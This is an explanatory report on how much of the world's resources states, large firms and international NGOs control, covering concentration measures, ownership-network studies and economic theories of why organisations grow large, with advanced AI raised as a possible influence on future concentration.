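# Large institutions, advanced AI and the control of shared resources

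## What do institution, influence and shared resource mean?

Large organisations direct a good part of what the world produces and owns. Governments tax, spend and hold land. Large firms run mines, shipping lines and data centres, and some charities manage programmes in dozens of countries. Their influence extends beyond their property. A company's contract terms bind suppliers it does not own, and its advertising changes what strangers buy. Advanced AI means AI systems that can do much of the work of skilled people, including long tasks with little supervision. It may increase large organisations' property and influence, reduce them by giving small groups abilities that used to require a large staff, or leave control roughly where it is. Which of these happens matters most for shared resources, which many people depend on at once, such as fisheries, power grids, orbits around the Earth and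 public knowledge, because one large user's decisions affect everyone else.

Several words in this claim have more than one established meaning, and the evidence for and against the claim depends on which meanings one uses.

### Institutions

Economists often use "institution" to mean a rule or constraint rather than an organisation. The economic historian Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life. He included informal constraints, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct, as well as constitutions, laws and property rights. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players, among which he listed political parties, city councils, regulators, firms, trade unions, family farms, churches and universities.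 In these terms, a drug company that holds patents is an organisation operating under the institution of patent law.

This report uses "institution" in its more everyday sense, to mean an organisation with central management that allocates large resources or sets rules for many people: a state, a large firm or an international NGO. An international NGO is a private non-profit organisation that works in several countries, so the United Nations, whose members are states, is not one. The report uses "rules" for what North called institutions.

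His distinction is still worth keeping because organisations help make the rules they operate under. North argued that formal rules usually serve the people with enough bargaining power to make them, and need not be efficient for society as a whole. He also thought that the rules determine which organisations come into existence, so a society that rewards piracy will produce organisations that practise it. An organisation that grows large under one set of rules may therefore be well placed to write later ones.

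This report's definition of an institution is close to one that Moss, Clayton and Green suggested in a post about their plans for 2021. They were writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. An earlier essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had called for better decisions in "key institutions" without explaining which institutions those were. Moss and colleagues suggested that they are centrally managed bodies, of one or more people, that can directly allocate disproportionate funds or set rules, incentives and norms for many. They offered this only as a first step. The definition has no threshold for "disproportionate", and "one or more people" would seem to admit a single very rich donor. They also left open whether legislatures belong, since a parliament decides by the votes of many members and has no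 central manager. This report counts a legislature as part of its state. The lower boundary is still vague, so it is unclear whether a regional bank qualifies, but this matters little when the question is about the very largest organisations.

### Direct control and reach

An app store is a service people use to find and install software on their phones. The firm that owns the store owns its code, its trademarks and perhaps its servers. It allocates scarce things, such as places on the front page, the working hours of the staff who review new apps, and the income from commissions. It sets rules for developers about which payment systems an app may use and what data the app may collect. It also persuades people, using advertisements and recommendations to influence which apps they want.

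Direct control is the power to decide how a resource is used because one owns it, manages it or has legal authority over it. Owning and allocating are both forms of direct control, but allocating does not require ownership. For example, a pension fund manager decides where to invest savings that belong to other people.

Reach is an institution's influence, through rules, dependence or persuasion, over resources and people it does not directly control. For example, an app store's owner does not own a developer's company. But if most of the developer's customers arrive through the store, a change in the store's terms can force the developer to rebuild or abandon its product. The same change at a store with few users would have little effect, because the developer would not depend on that store.

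Setting rules can be either direct control or reach. A state that limits the catch in its own waters has direct control because it is using its legal authority. If foreign manufacturers redesign a product to meet the same state's import rules, that is reach. A rough test is whether the institution can decide the matter itself or can only change what someone else decides.

Ownership also comes apart on inspection. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, describe it as a bundle of five rights:

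- access, the right to enter and enjoy a resource without taking anything from it;
- extraction, the right to take units of it, such as fish or water;
- management, the right to regulate its use and improve it;
- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter and take;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Different people often hold different rights in the bundle. As Hess and Ostrom point out, the holder of a tradable fishing quota has no say in how the fishery is managed or who takes part in it, even though the quota looks like private property. Similarly, developers may enter an app store and earn money there, while the firm that runs it keeps the other three rights.

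A legal right to a resource does not always bring control over it. Many developing countries nationalised land and water that local users had managed, but Hess and Ostrom report that the governments frequently lacked the money and staff to keep anyone out. Resources that legally belonged to the state were therefore open to everyone in practice.

### Shared resources and the four types of good

A shared resource is one that many people depend on and that no single user can fairly claim as its own, whoever holds legal title. The word "fairly" makes this partly a moral judgement, and people will disagree about particular cases. Economists classify goods more neutrally, by how hard it is to exclude people from using them and by whether one person's use leaves less for others (subtractability). These two properties give four types of good, shown here with examples from Hess and Ostrom.

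| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude users** | Common-pool resource: irrigation systems, libraries | Public good: a sunset, common knowledge |
| **Easy to exclude users** | Private good: doughnuts, personal computers | Toll or club good: country clubs, day-care centres |

A sea fishery is the standard example of a common-pool resource, because keeping boats off open water is expensive and any fish one boat catches is no longer available to the others. The stock, which produces new fish every year, is distinct from the fish that people take out of it. Managing a fishery requires rules about who may enter and rules about how much they may take, when, and with what equipment.

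An orbit resembles a fishery in both respects. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim any part of space as its territory, and each new satellite takes up room and adds to the risk of collision. For decades, however, the price of a rocket kept out nearly everyone who was legally allowed to use orbit. Geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, is a partial exception to this open access because states coordinate positions and radio frequencies there through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

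A power grid is harder to classify because it provides several goods at once. Electricity is a private good because the supplier can meter it and a kilowatt-hour that heats one house cannot heat another. The wires are more like a toll good while they have spare capacity, but at peak hours one large new user leaves less capacity for the others. The operator cannot withhold the grid's steady frequency from any one connected customer, and a big enough mismatch between supply and demand in one place degrades it for everybody. In that respect the grid behaves like a common-pool resource, even if one company owns all of it.

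An encyclopedia raises a similar difficulty, which Hess and Ostrom help clarify by separating the ideas in a work from the artifact that carries them, such as a book or a web page, and from the facility that stores the artifacts, such as a library or the Internet. The ideas are close to a pure public good because one reader's understanding takes nothing from another's and copyright does not cover ideas, though secrecy can still keep people from them. A printed volume is a private good. A website can serve many readers at once, so it is a toll good with a paywall and nearly a public good without one. But even a free online encyclopedia depends on scarcer resources, since its servers can become congested and its editors have limited time.

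According to *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2022), Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, the political scientists behind much of this classification, held that both properties are matters of degree and depend on the technology and rules of the time. A paywall can turn a public good into a toll good. Satellite tracking of ships makes it cheaper to keep boats out of a distant fishery. An institution that can change the technology or the rules can therefore change what type of good everyone else is dealing with.

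The type of good does not determine who owns it. Governments, companies, individuals and local communities all own common-pool resources, and Hess and Ostrom cite successes and failures under each type of owner. They also stress the difference between common property, where a defined group may exclude outsiders, and open access, where nobody may exclude anyone. Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" concerns open access.

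### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a total, such as sales, assets or computing power, that the few largest holders have. The simplest measure is the top share, which is the percentage held by the largest firm or by the largest four. It does not show how the shares are divided within the top group. For example, the top-four share is 100 per cent both in a market where four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of sales and in one where four firms have 25 per cent each.

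The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or Herfindahl index for short, reflects this difference. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, and the squaring gives large firms extra weight. The unequal market scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the equal one scores 4 × 625 = 2,500. A single seller gives the maximum score of 10,000, and a great many small sellers give a score close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 4 for the equal market and about 3.3 for the unequal one.

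According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), US competition authorities generally treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so both examples qualify. In such a market, they presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger between the firms with 20 and 10 per cent would raise it by 400. These thresholds are policy choices. The 2010 guidelines set the line for high concentration at 2,500, as Macheel (2024) explains, and the 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800. JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* reports that the agencies' new leadership confirmed the 2023 guidelines in February 2025, despite speculation that it would drop them.

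A high score does not always mean that a firm has power. The score depends on how one defines the market. Macheel gives the example of the iPhone, which might compete with all mobile phones, with all smartphones or only with expensive ones. A narrower market tends to look more concentrated. The index also leaves out firms that could enter the market, and a company with 90 per cent of sales may have to behave well if a rival could set up within a month.

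Even in a simple theoretical market, pricing power depends on the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent) as well as the Herfindahl index. In the Cournot model, where firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to produce, each firm's profit margin equals its market share divided by this elasticity. The average margin, weighted by market share, is therefore the Herfindahl index (calculated with shares as fractions) divided by the elasticity. The unequal market above has an index of 0.30, so the average margin is 10 per cent of the price if the elasticity is 3, and 20 per cent if buyers have fewer alternatives and the elasticity is 1.5.

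High profits in concentrated markets are ambiguous too. *Price Concentration Studies*, a survey on the Department of Justice's website, quotes the economists Paul Calem and Gerald Carlino, who observed in 1991 that such profits may come from lower costs rather than weak competition. It also quotes the opposing view, that prices rise with concentration on a variety of measures. More recent evidence suggests that the index is at least informative. Macheel cites work by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman on large US retail mergers between 2006 and 2017. Price increases were 5.1 percentage points larger after mergers that raised the index by more than 200 points than after those that raised it by less than 100.

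All of this concerns power over prices, but reach includes other kinds of power. An NGO may sell nothing and still set standards that manufacturers follow, and the app store's share of software sales would be a poor measure of its power over developers. Concentration is best used as evidence about direct control, and only together with facts about how easily competitors can enter, what alternatives exist and how much people depend on the institution.

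### AI models, agents and open weights

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a language model, developers feed it huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further, using human or automated ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Training can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and each use of the finished model requires further computing power. The computing power used for training and running models is usually called "compute". An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something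 stops it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters to itself and can set prices, turn customers away or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. In the terms used above, access to a closed model is roughly a toll good, while published weights are close to a public good, since one more copy takes nothing from anybody. The chips needed to run either kind are private goods. A single figure therefore cannot describe concentration in AI, because control of usable models could be spreading while control of the chips that run them is narrowing.

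## How much do states, firms and international NGOs control?

On nearly every measure, the largest states rank first, the largest firms second and international NGOs a very distant third. The comparison is inexact because governments publish budgets, companies publish sales and assets, and charities publish income. A fund manager may also vote on shares worth trillions of dollars that belong to other people.

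### States

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, reports that governments at all levels in its member countries spent an average of 42.6 per cent of GDP in 2023. (GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, minus the inputs used up in producing it.) The average reached 48.3 per cent in 2020, when governments were supporting their economies through the pandemic. In Finland, government spending was 57.5 per cent of GDP in 2024. Government spending per person in 2023, adjusted for price differences, ranged from $5,687 in Mexico to $65,697 in Luxembourg.

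The figure of two-fifths of the economy measures how much money passes through the state, which is more than the state uses itself. A state pension, for example, counts as government spending, but the pensioner decides what to buy with it. The figure also leaves out what a state controls by law without spending much, such as the right to fish in its waters.

States own companies too. According to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024*, 126 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue were state-owned in 2023, up from 34 in 2000. They had $53.5 trillion in assets, more than $12 trillion in annual revenue and 21 million employees. The asset figure needs some care because several of these companies are banks, whose assets are mostly loans. A state bank that lends to a factory has some influence over it but does not run it.

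State ownership varies widely between markets. Companies in which the public sector owns more than a quarter of the shares make up 12 per cent of the value of the world's stock markets. They make up 2 per cent in the OECD area and over 40 per cent in some other markets. Most OECD governments therefore exercise control mainly through taxes, spending and law, while some other governments also own a large part of industry.

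Finally, states control resources through their investments. Global SWF (2026), a firm that tracks state-owned investors, put their total holdings at $60 trillion at the end of 2025. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, often from oil or trade surpluses, held over $15 trillion of this. Invest in Spain's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) also gives a total of more than $15 trillion, spread over 109 funds. The rest of the $60 trillion consists of public pension funds and central banks' foreign reserves, according to the pensions magazine Benefits Canada. These holdings give states different kinds of control. A sovereign wealth fund can buy a port if its government wants one, whereas a public pension fund invests money it owes to future pensioners, and a central bank keeps reserves mainly to defend its currency.

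The total has been growing, partly because share prices have risen. Global share prices rose 21.5 per cent in 2025, so a fund that kept the same shares all year would have become much richer without gaining any votes. New investments by sovereign wealth and public pension funds came to $278 billion, less than half of one per cent of the $60 trillion.

Adding the $60 trillion to the $53.5 trillion would count some assets twice. If a sovereign wealth fund owns a state airline, for example, the airline lists its aircraft as assets and the fund lists its shares in the airline. Central bank reserves raise a similar problem because they consist largely of other governments' debt, which one state counts as wealth and another has to repay. An older estimate, in the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor, October 2018* (2018), covered the whole public sector in 31 countries that made up 61 per cent of the world economy.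 It put public assets there at $101 trillion, or 219 per cent of those countries' GDP, with public corporations accounting for more than half. This is a gross figure, before subtracting what the governments owed.

### Large firms

The longest record of how big firms have become comes from American tax returns. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised statistics that the US tax authority has published since 1918. The returns of individual companies are confidential, but the published tables sort corporations into size classes and give the number of firms and their combined assets, sales or income in each class. The boundary of the top 1 per cent usually falls inside a class, so Kwon and colleagues estimated how firms were spread within it by fitting a Pareto curve to each class and interpolating between the results. A Pareto curve describes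 how quickly firms become rarer as size increases. The choice of curve seems to matter little, because estimates made with a different curve, or by simply adding up the top classes, had a correlation above 0.99 with the original ones.

One study found that the top 1 per cent of corporations by assets held 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent in 2018. The top 0.1 per cent's share rose from 47 to 88 per cent over the same period. Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services, retail and wholesale trade.

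The top 1 per cent of corporations in the United States includes tens of thousands of companies, because the country has millions of corporations, many of them tiny. If many new small firms formed, the share of the top 1 per cent could rise without any large firm growing, because the group would then include more companies. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1 per cent against the top 10 per cent, and concentration still rose. They also note that studies of very few firms, such as the 20 largest, tend to find weaker trends. The tax data are therefore strong evidence that large companies have displaced small ones, but much weaker evidence that a handful of companies is taking over.

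Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, collected similar official statistics for ten more countries in Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania. Long series on sales exist for the United States, Germany, Austria, France, Switzerland and Denmark. In these six countries, the top 1 per cent of firms by sales typically made about 50 per cent of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 per cent by the 2010s. For the other countries, Ma and colleagues had to use other measures, such as net income in Australia, Canada and Singapore, and concentration rose by these measures too. The study covers only market economies and does not include China.

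The share of workers employed by the top 1 per cent of firms, ranked by number of employees, however, stayed at roughly half throughout the twentieth century. The NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts the 2020 share at about 47 per cent in Switzerland and nearly 60 per cent in the United States. In retail and wholesale trade, however, employment became concentrated almost as much as sales. In most of the economy, then, large firms have increased their share of sales and capital but not their share of employees. Ma and colleagues suggest automation as a possible reason.

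Concentration is an unreliable guide to market power even within a single market, and national figures are less reliable still. When a national supermarket chain opens in a town that had only one shop, the chain grows and national concentration rises, but the town's residents have more choice. Conversely, Ma and colleagues mention a fairly small rental company that has almost a monopoly on housing in one Chicago neighbourhood, and probably more market power than most Walmart stores. Kwon and colleagues found no long-term trend in American corporate profits as a share of sales. If concentration had steadily increased pricing power everywhere, that share would probably have risen too, though an average over the whole economy could hide large changes in particular markets.

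### Who controls the companies

The concentration figures treat each company as a separate decision-maker. But companies own shares in one another, and a few large shareholders might control many companies that look independent.

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) made the first attempt to measure corporate control worldwide in *The network of global corporate control*. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a commercial database from 2007 and followed every recorded shareholding up to the owners and down to the subsidiaries. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders, with a million ownership links.

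The next step was to turn ownership into control. In their main model, a shareholder with more than half of a company's shares has full control of it and the other shareholders have none. Suppose that firm A owns 60 per cent of firm B, and B owns 60 per cent of firm C. A's indirect ownership of C is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, but A can tell B how to vote, so A controls C completely. A holder's "network control" is the total revenue of all the companies it controls in this way, directly or through others. If B has revenue of $10 billion and C has $5 billion, A's network control is $15 billion. In symbols,

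cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (vⱼ + cⱼ),

where cᵢ is the network control of holder i, Cᵢⱼ is the degree of control that i has over company j, and vⱼ is the revenue of j.

This formula overstates control when companies own each other in a circle, because it counts the same revenue repeatedly. In a small test network of six firms, each worth one unit, it gave one firm control over 54 units. Vitali and colleagues wrote an algorithm that removes the repeated counting, which reduced that firm's control to less than four units.

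With this correction, they found that 737 holders, 0.61 per cent of those in the network, had 80 per cent of the control over the value of all the transnational corporations. Revenue was much less concentrated, with the top 4.35 per cent accounting for 80 per cent of it. A group of 147 corporations, linked by shareholdings in each other, had nearly 40 per cent of total control, and three-quarters of this core were financial firms. Two other ways of turning shares into control gave similar results, with 648 and 763 holders.

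Many of these financial firms manage shares for other people. Barclays came first in the ranking, followed by the American fund managers Capital Group and Fidelity. The dividends and gains on a fund's shares belong to its savers, so the results would be badly misleading as a measure of wealth. They are less misleading as a measure of control, because the fund's manager usually casts the votes.

Managers may not use the voting power they hold. Vitali and colleagues cite research in which Fidelity's funds voted against company management on governance proposals only 33 per cent of the time, while 11 other fund groups did so more than 60 per cent of the time on average. They also say that no study has shown whether the core has ever acted as a bloc. Their term for the core, a "super-entity", suggests more coordination than their evidence supports. The ranking is also old enough to include Lehman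 Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, in 34th place.

Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, made two technical criticisms. In the example above, A controls C, but the formula also counts B as controlling C, so it counts C's revenue twice. The main model also requires a majority, so it leaves out the influence of a shareholder with many minority stakes. They instead estimated how often each shareholder would be decisive if shareholders formed majorities at random. If three shareholders have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a company, any two of them make a majority, so each is decisive a third of the time despite the unequal stakes. A shareholder with a one-third chance of being decisive in a company with $30 billion in revenue would score $10 billion.

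Their results for 2016, from data on 49 million companies, look quite different. Seven of the top 20 ultimate controllers were governments. China's came first with $7.4 trillion in company revenue, ahead of Norway's with $2.6 trillion. BlackRock, the largest fund manager, had the most direct voting power of any shareholder but ranked 31,340th as an ultimate controller, because the method passes an intermediary's power up to its own shareholders. This is a strange result for anyone who wants to know who decides how to vote, since BlackRock's shareholders do not normally choose its votes at thousands of other companies.

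*The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) uses data from December 2020 to measure how much control passes through each holder, including intermediaries. The table gives its figures for the Chinese and Norwegian governments and for the "Big Three" managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list instead of picking a few.

| Holder | Company revenue under its potential control | Outside owner most likely to control the holder |
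|---|---|---|
| Government of China | $16.75 trillion | none |
| BlackRock | $7.87 trillion | Government of Kuwait (14% chance) |
| Vanguard | $7.73 trillion | none (its own funds own it) |
| State Street | $3.62 trillion | Johnson family, owners of Fidelity (8% chance) |
| Government of Norway | $2.74 trillion | none |

The figures overlap because control of one company can pass through several holders, so they should not be added together. They measure companies' revenue, not the value of the shares a fund manages. China's increase since the 2016 estimate is not a clean measure of growth, because the two papers analysed different sets of companies. Above all, the figures describe potential control. Mizuno and colleagues cite a finding that in 2015 the Big Three combined were the largest owner in 88 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500, but that their stakes rarely exceeded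 10 per cent. They would need other shareholders' votes to win a contested decision.

The studies rank holders differently because they define control differently, and the figure of 737 holders is best read as a dated estimate of who could exert influence. Each finds that potential control is far more concentrated than it appears from a list of separate companies. In the later estimates, the Chinese government has the largest share, and a few fund managers hold most of the other top places.

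### Comparing firms with states

Revenue and GDP measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that a company is bigger than a country, although people often use the comparison that way. A supermarket that buys groceries for $75 and sells them for $100 has revenue of $100 but contributes only $25 to GDP, which is the value it added. The other $75 was already counted as the contributions of the farmer and the food manufacturer.

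Martins (2026), in *Top 100 Economies*, avoids this by comparing company revenue with government revenue. The top 100 includes 67 companies and 33 states, almost the same as the 69 and 31 in a similar ranking from 2016. The United States ranks first with $8.6 trillion. The highest-ranked company is Walmart, in 13th place with $681 billion, just ahead of Amazon and then the government of Australia.

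The count of 67 companies to 33 states makes companies look more dominant than they are. The states in the ranking collect about $31 trillion in total, roughly twice the companies' $16 trillion. Some of the companies also belong to states, including Saudi Aramco, China's State Grid and the four big Chinese state banks. Even the revenue totals overstate how much companies can spend freely, since Walmart has to spend most of its revenue on the goods it sells, whereas Australia does not have to buy anything to collect a tax. Martins himself calls the ranking a map of economic scale and warns against reading it as a measure of political authority. Australia, for example, can pass laws that Walmart's Australian suppliers must obey, and Walmart has no equivalent power.

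Still, a company with Walmart's revenue handles more money than all but a dozen governments, and its purchasing decisions affect many suppliers. Of the 67 companies, 31 are based in the United States and 19 in China, so two governments have legal authority over the headquarters of three-quarters of them.

### International NGOs

International NGOs are small by comparison, and the best figures on them are national. *Who are the largest INGOs in the US*, by the aid news organisation Devex, puts the combined annual income of the 50 largest American ones at $27.5 billion. The largest, Direct Relief, had $2.4 billion, about 9 per cent of the total, according to Devex's *Is the Big Aid era ending, as INGOs pivot local?* Devex also found that 30 large NGOs in Britain had a combined income of £5.8 billion ($7.8 billion). Save the Children International had nearly £1.3 billion, more than a fifth of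 that.

Together these 80 organisations had about $35 billion, though this may count some donations twice if a charity's American branch passes money to an international office in London. Walmart takes in about 19 times as much, and the US government collects the same sum in a day and a half. International NGOs therefore hold very few resources compared with states and large firms. An NGO can still matter a great deal in a particular place, where it may run the only clinic, and its influence on rules and opinion may be out of proportion to its budget.

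International NGOs also depend on states for much of their money. Of the 50 American organisations, 18 get at least half their income from government grants, so the same dollar can appear in both a government's spending and an NGO's income. The figures for the 50 come from tax filings that predate the large US aid cuts of 2025, and their combined income had already fallen by 3.3 per cent after inflation. ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations, reports that international humanitarian funding, which includes money for UN agencies as well as NGOs, fell by 10 per cent in 2024. Lazer (2025), in *Trends in international humanitarian funding*, a chapter based on ALNAP's data, calls this the largest drop on record.

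The effect of the later cuts on an individual NGO depends on its donors. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) worked in 39 countries in 2025 and had an income of $859.9 million, 4 per cent less in Norwegian kroner than in 2024 (NRC 2026). The Norwegian government gave 16.7 per cent of this income, and the humanitarian bureau of the former US aid agency, USAID, gave 14 per cent. Two governments therefore supplied almost a third of the NRC's income, and either could reduce its contribution without the NRC's consent.

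## Why do some organisations grow so large?

Every firm makes some of what it needs and buys the rest. A carmaker, for example, may build its own engines and buy its tyres. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, used this choice to explain why firms exist and what limits their size. His theory is still the usual starting point, but it explains little about why some firms are a thousand times larger than their competitors. It also does not apply to states, which can force people to fund them.

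### Making or buying

Buying something in a market takes work as well as money. The buyer has to find out who sells it and for how much, negotiate, and agree a contract, and repeat this for the next purchase. A long contract saves some of this work, but buyers often cannot say a year ahead exactly what they will need. Employment avoids this problem because the contract leaves the details open. An employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer decides later what the instructions will be.

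Coase argued that although firms save these costs, a single giant firm does not produce everything because management becomes more expensive as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market or having another firm organise it. Suppose that, on top of the cost of the work itself, dealing with an outside contractor costs $100 per task, while managing the first task internally costs $40, the second $60, the third $80 and so on. The firm will take on four tasks and contract out the fifth, which would cost $120 to manage internally.

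Coase suggested several reasons why these costs rise. Each extra transaction may take more effort to organise, especially if it is far away or unlike the firm's other work. Managers with more to oversee may make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. Some people would also rather work in a small business, so a large one may have to pay them more. Adam Smith, as Ma and colleagues recall, thought that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail in large companies, whose managers look after other people's money.

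Laws also affect how large firms grow. A sales tax applies when one firm sells to another but not when one department supplies another, so it makes firms larger than they would otherwise be. Coase doubted that such measures had created firms, but because they can increase a firm's size, a large firm is not necessarily an efficient one.

### Economies of scale and network effects

An organisation has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it produces more. This usually happens because of fixed costs, which a firm has to pay however much it makes. For example, a workshop might cost $10,000 to set up and make chairs for $10 each, while an automated factory might cost $1 million and make them for $5 each. At 10,000 chairs, the average cost per chair is $11 in the workshop and $105 in the factory. At a million chairs, it is $10.01 in the workshop and $6 in the factory. The factory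 is cheaper only above 198,000 chairs, so it only makes sense for a firm that can sell more than that.

Kwon and colleagues, whose tax data show a century of rising concentration in the United States, used a model with the same structure. Firms differ in productivity and choose between an old technology and a new one with higher fixed costs and lower running costs. Only the most productive firms choose the new one, because only they sell enough to recover the fixed cost. The others can survive if their products are different enough, but they stay small. As the new technology gets better at large volumes, the top firms' share of sales and the whole industry's output both rise.

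Measuring economies of scale directly is difficult because company accounts do not reliably separate fixed from running costs. The economist George Stigler proposed in 1958 that researchers instead observe which sizes of firm gain market share over time, on the assumption that these are the efficient ones. This test is practical, but a firm might also gain share by buying its rivals or obtaining a favourable law, so the test cannot establish efficiency by itself.

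Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Ten telephones allow 45 pairs of people to talk, and twenty allow 190. The network's value probably grows more slowly than the number of pairs, since most people only want to call a few others. Network effects can also work between two groups, as when an app store with many customers attracts developers, whose apps attract more customers. Unlike economies of scale, network effects can make a firm grow even if its costs per unit never fall.

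Network effects may have helped to concentrate the American taxi industry. ITIF, a think tank that opposes a radical tightening of antitrust law, reports in *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* that the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 18 per cent in 2002 to 77 per cent in 2017, presumably because Uber and Lyft entered the market. Passengers prefer an app with many drivers, and drivers prefer one with many passengers. But a driver can run both apps at once, which makes it easier for a second firm to survive. Email also has strong network effects, but nobody owns it because it uses open standards that let people with different providers write to each other. Network effects therefore favour a large network, but not necessarily one controlled by a single firm.

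### The Lucas model

Coase argued that rising management costs eventually stop a firm from growing. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, proposed that differences in managerial talent determine who becomes a manager and how many workers each manager has. A simplified version of his theory, with labour as the only input, shows how small differences in talent can produce very large firms.

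A manager with talent z and n workers produces

y = z·n^γ,

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. It measures how well output keeps up as the workforce grows. If γ is 0.8, doubling the workforce raises output by 74 per cent, and if γ is 0.9, by 87 per cent. If γ were 1, output would double as well, and management would place no limit on the firm's size.

Let the product sell for 1 and the wage be w, so that profit is z·n^γ − w·n. One more worker adds about γ·z·n^(γ−1) to output. This amount falls as the firm grows, and the manager keeps hiring until it equals the wage:

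γ·z·n^(γ−1) = w, which gives n = (γz/w)^(1/(1−γ)).

The exponent 1/(1−γ) does most of the work. It is 5 when γ is 0.8, so a manager who is twice as talented runs a firm 2⁵ = 32 times larger. ("Twice as talented" means producing twice as much with the same workforce.)

| γ | Exponent | Firm size if the manager is 10 per cent more talented | Firm size if the manager is twice as talented |
|---|---|---|---|
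| 0.8 | 5 | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.6 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.7 times | about 1 million times |

Better accounting or faster reporting might raise γ for every manager. The firms could not all grow, because the number of workers is limited. They would compete for workers and push up the wage, and workers would move from the weaker managers to the better ones. Suppose there are only two firms, and one manager is 10 per cent more talented than the other. She employs 62 per cent of the workers if γ is 0.8, 72 per cent if it is 0.9 and 87 per cent if it is 0.95. A small gain in everyone's ability to manage at scale is therefore enough to concentrate employment under the best managers, even if differences in talent stay the same.

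The model does not explain why one person's talent should affect thousands of workers. Rosen (1982) argues in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* that a good decision at the top of a hierarchy improves the work of everyone below. The size of the firm a manager controls therefore rises more than proportionately with the manager's talent, and the best managers earn very high incomes.

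The simplified model has a problem when applied to the last hundred years. At the best size, wages are always a fraction γ of sales, so a firm with 32 times the workers also has 32 times the sales. If γ had been rising, the largest firms' share of workers should have risen along with their share of sales. In most of the economy, their share of workers did not rise. The model explains well why firms differ so much in size, but explaining the historical trend requires something that lets sales grow without more staff.

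### States and international NGOs

Coase remarked that firms arise voluntarily, whereas a government imposes its planning on an industry. A state can also keep growing even when its services cost more than a competitor's would, because its taxpayers cannot easily go elsewhere. Theories of state growth therefore mostly explain why rulers want more revenue and what enables them to collect it.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew because of war, writing that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers needed money for armies, and to raise it they needed tax collectors, records and courts, many of which remained when the fighting stopped. Rulers who could not raise the money tended to lose territory to those who could.

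Borrowing also helped, because a government that lenders trust can pay for a war before the taxes come in. Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, describes Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that parliamentary rule in England after 1688–89 committed the government to repaying its loans. In this case, limits on the ruler's power may have increased the state's resources.

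War does not always build states, however, and some countries have had decades of it without developing a working tax administration. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson explain the difference by treating the ability to tax as an investment, which costs money now and brings in revenue later. A government has good reason to invest if it expects to spend the revenue on something most citizens want, such as defence against a foreign enemy. It has less reason if the country is divided and a rival group may soon control the money.

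The nineteenth-century German economist Adolph Wagner expected government spending to grow faster than the economy as countries industrialised, because crowded cities need more policing, sanitation and regulation, and richer people want more education and welfare. His explanation fits modern budgets better than war does, since most rich countries now spend far more on pensions and health care than on their armed forces. But wealth does not determine the size of the state. The United States is richer per person than Finland, yet its government spends a much smaller share of GDP.

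A powerful state, or a powerful group within one, may be able to stay powerful. In Acemoglu's framework, wealth gives people informal power, for example to organise or to influence legislators, and political rules give them formal power. Both kinds of power affect future rules and the future distribution of wealth, so a group that benefits from the present rules can use its power to keep them. Acemoglu stresses that this is possible but not inevitable. Costa Rica and Guatemala once belonged to the same colonial kingdom, but Guatemala's rules after independence were much more repressive, partly because the two countries began with different farm sizes and indigenous populations.

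An international NGO grows by persuading donors, since it cannot tax anyone. Fundraising has economies of scale. A television appeal costs about the same for a charity with one programme as for a charity with fifty, and a well-known name makes the next appeal easier. Government donors also have a reason to prefer large NGOs, since checking one grant of $50 million takes fewer staff than checking fifty grants of $1 million. A large NGO already employs the accountants and lawyers needed to meet donors' rules, and each completed grant strengthens its next application. An NGO can therefore grow large without being better than a small local organisation at running a clinic.

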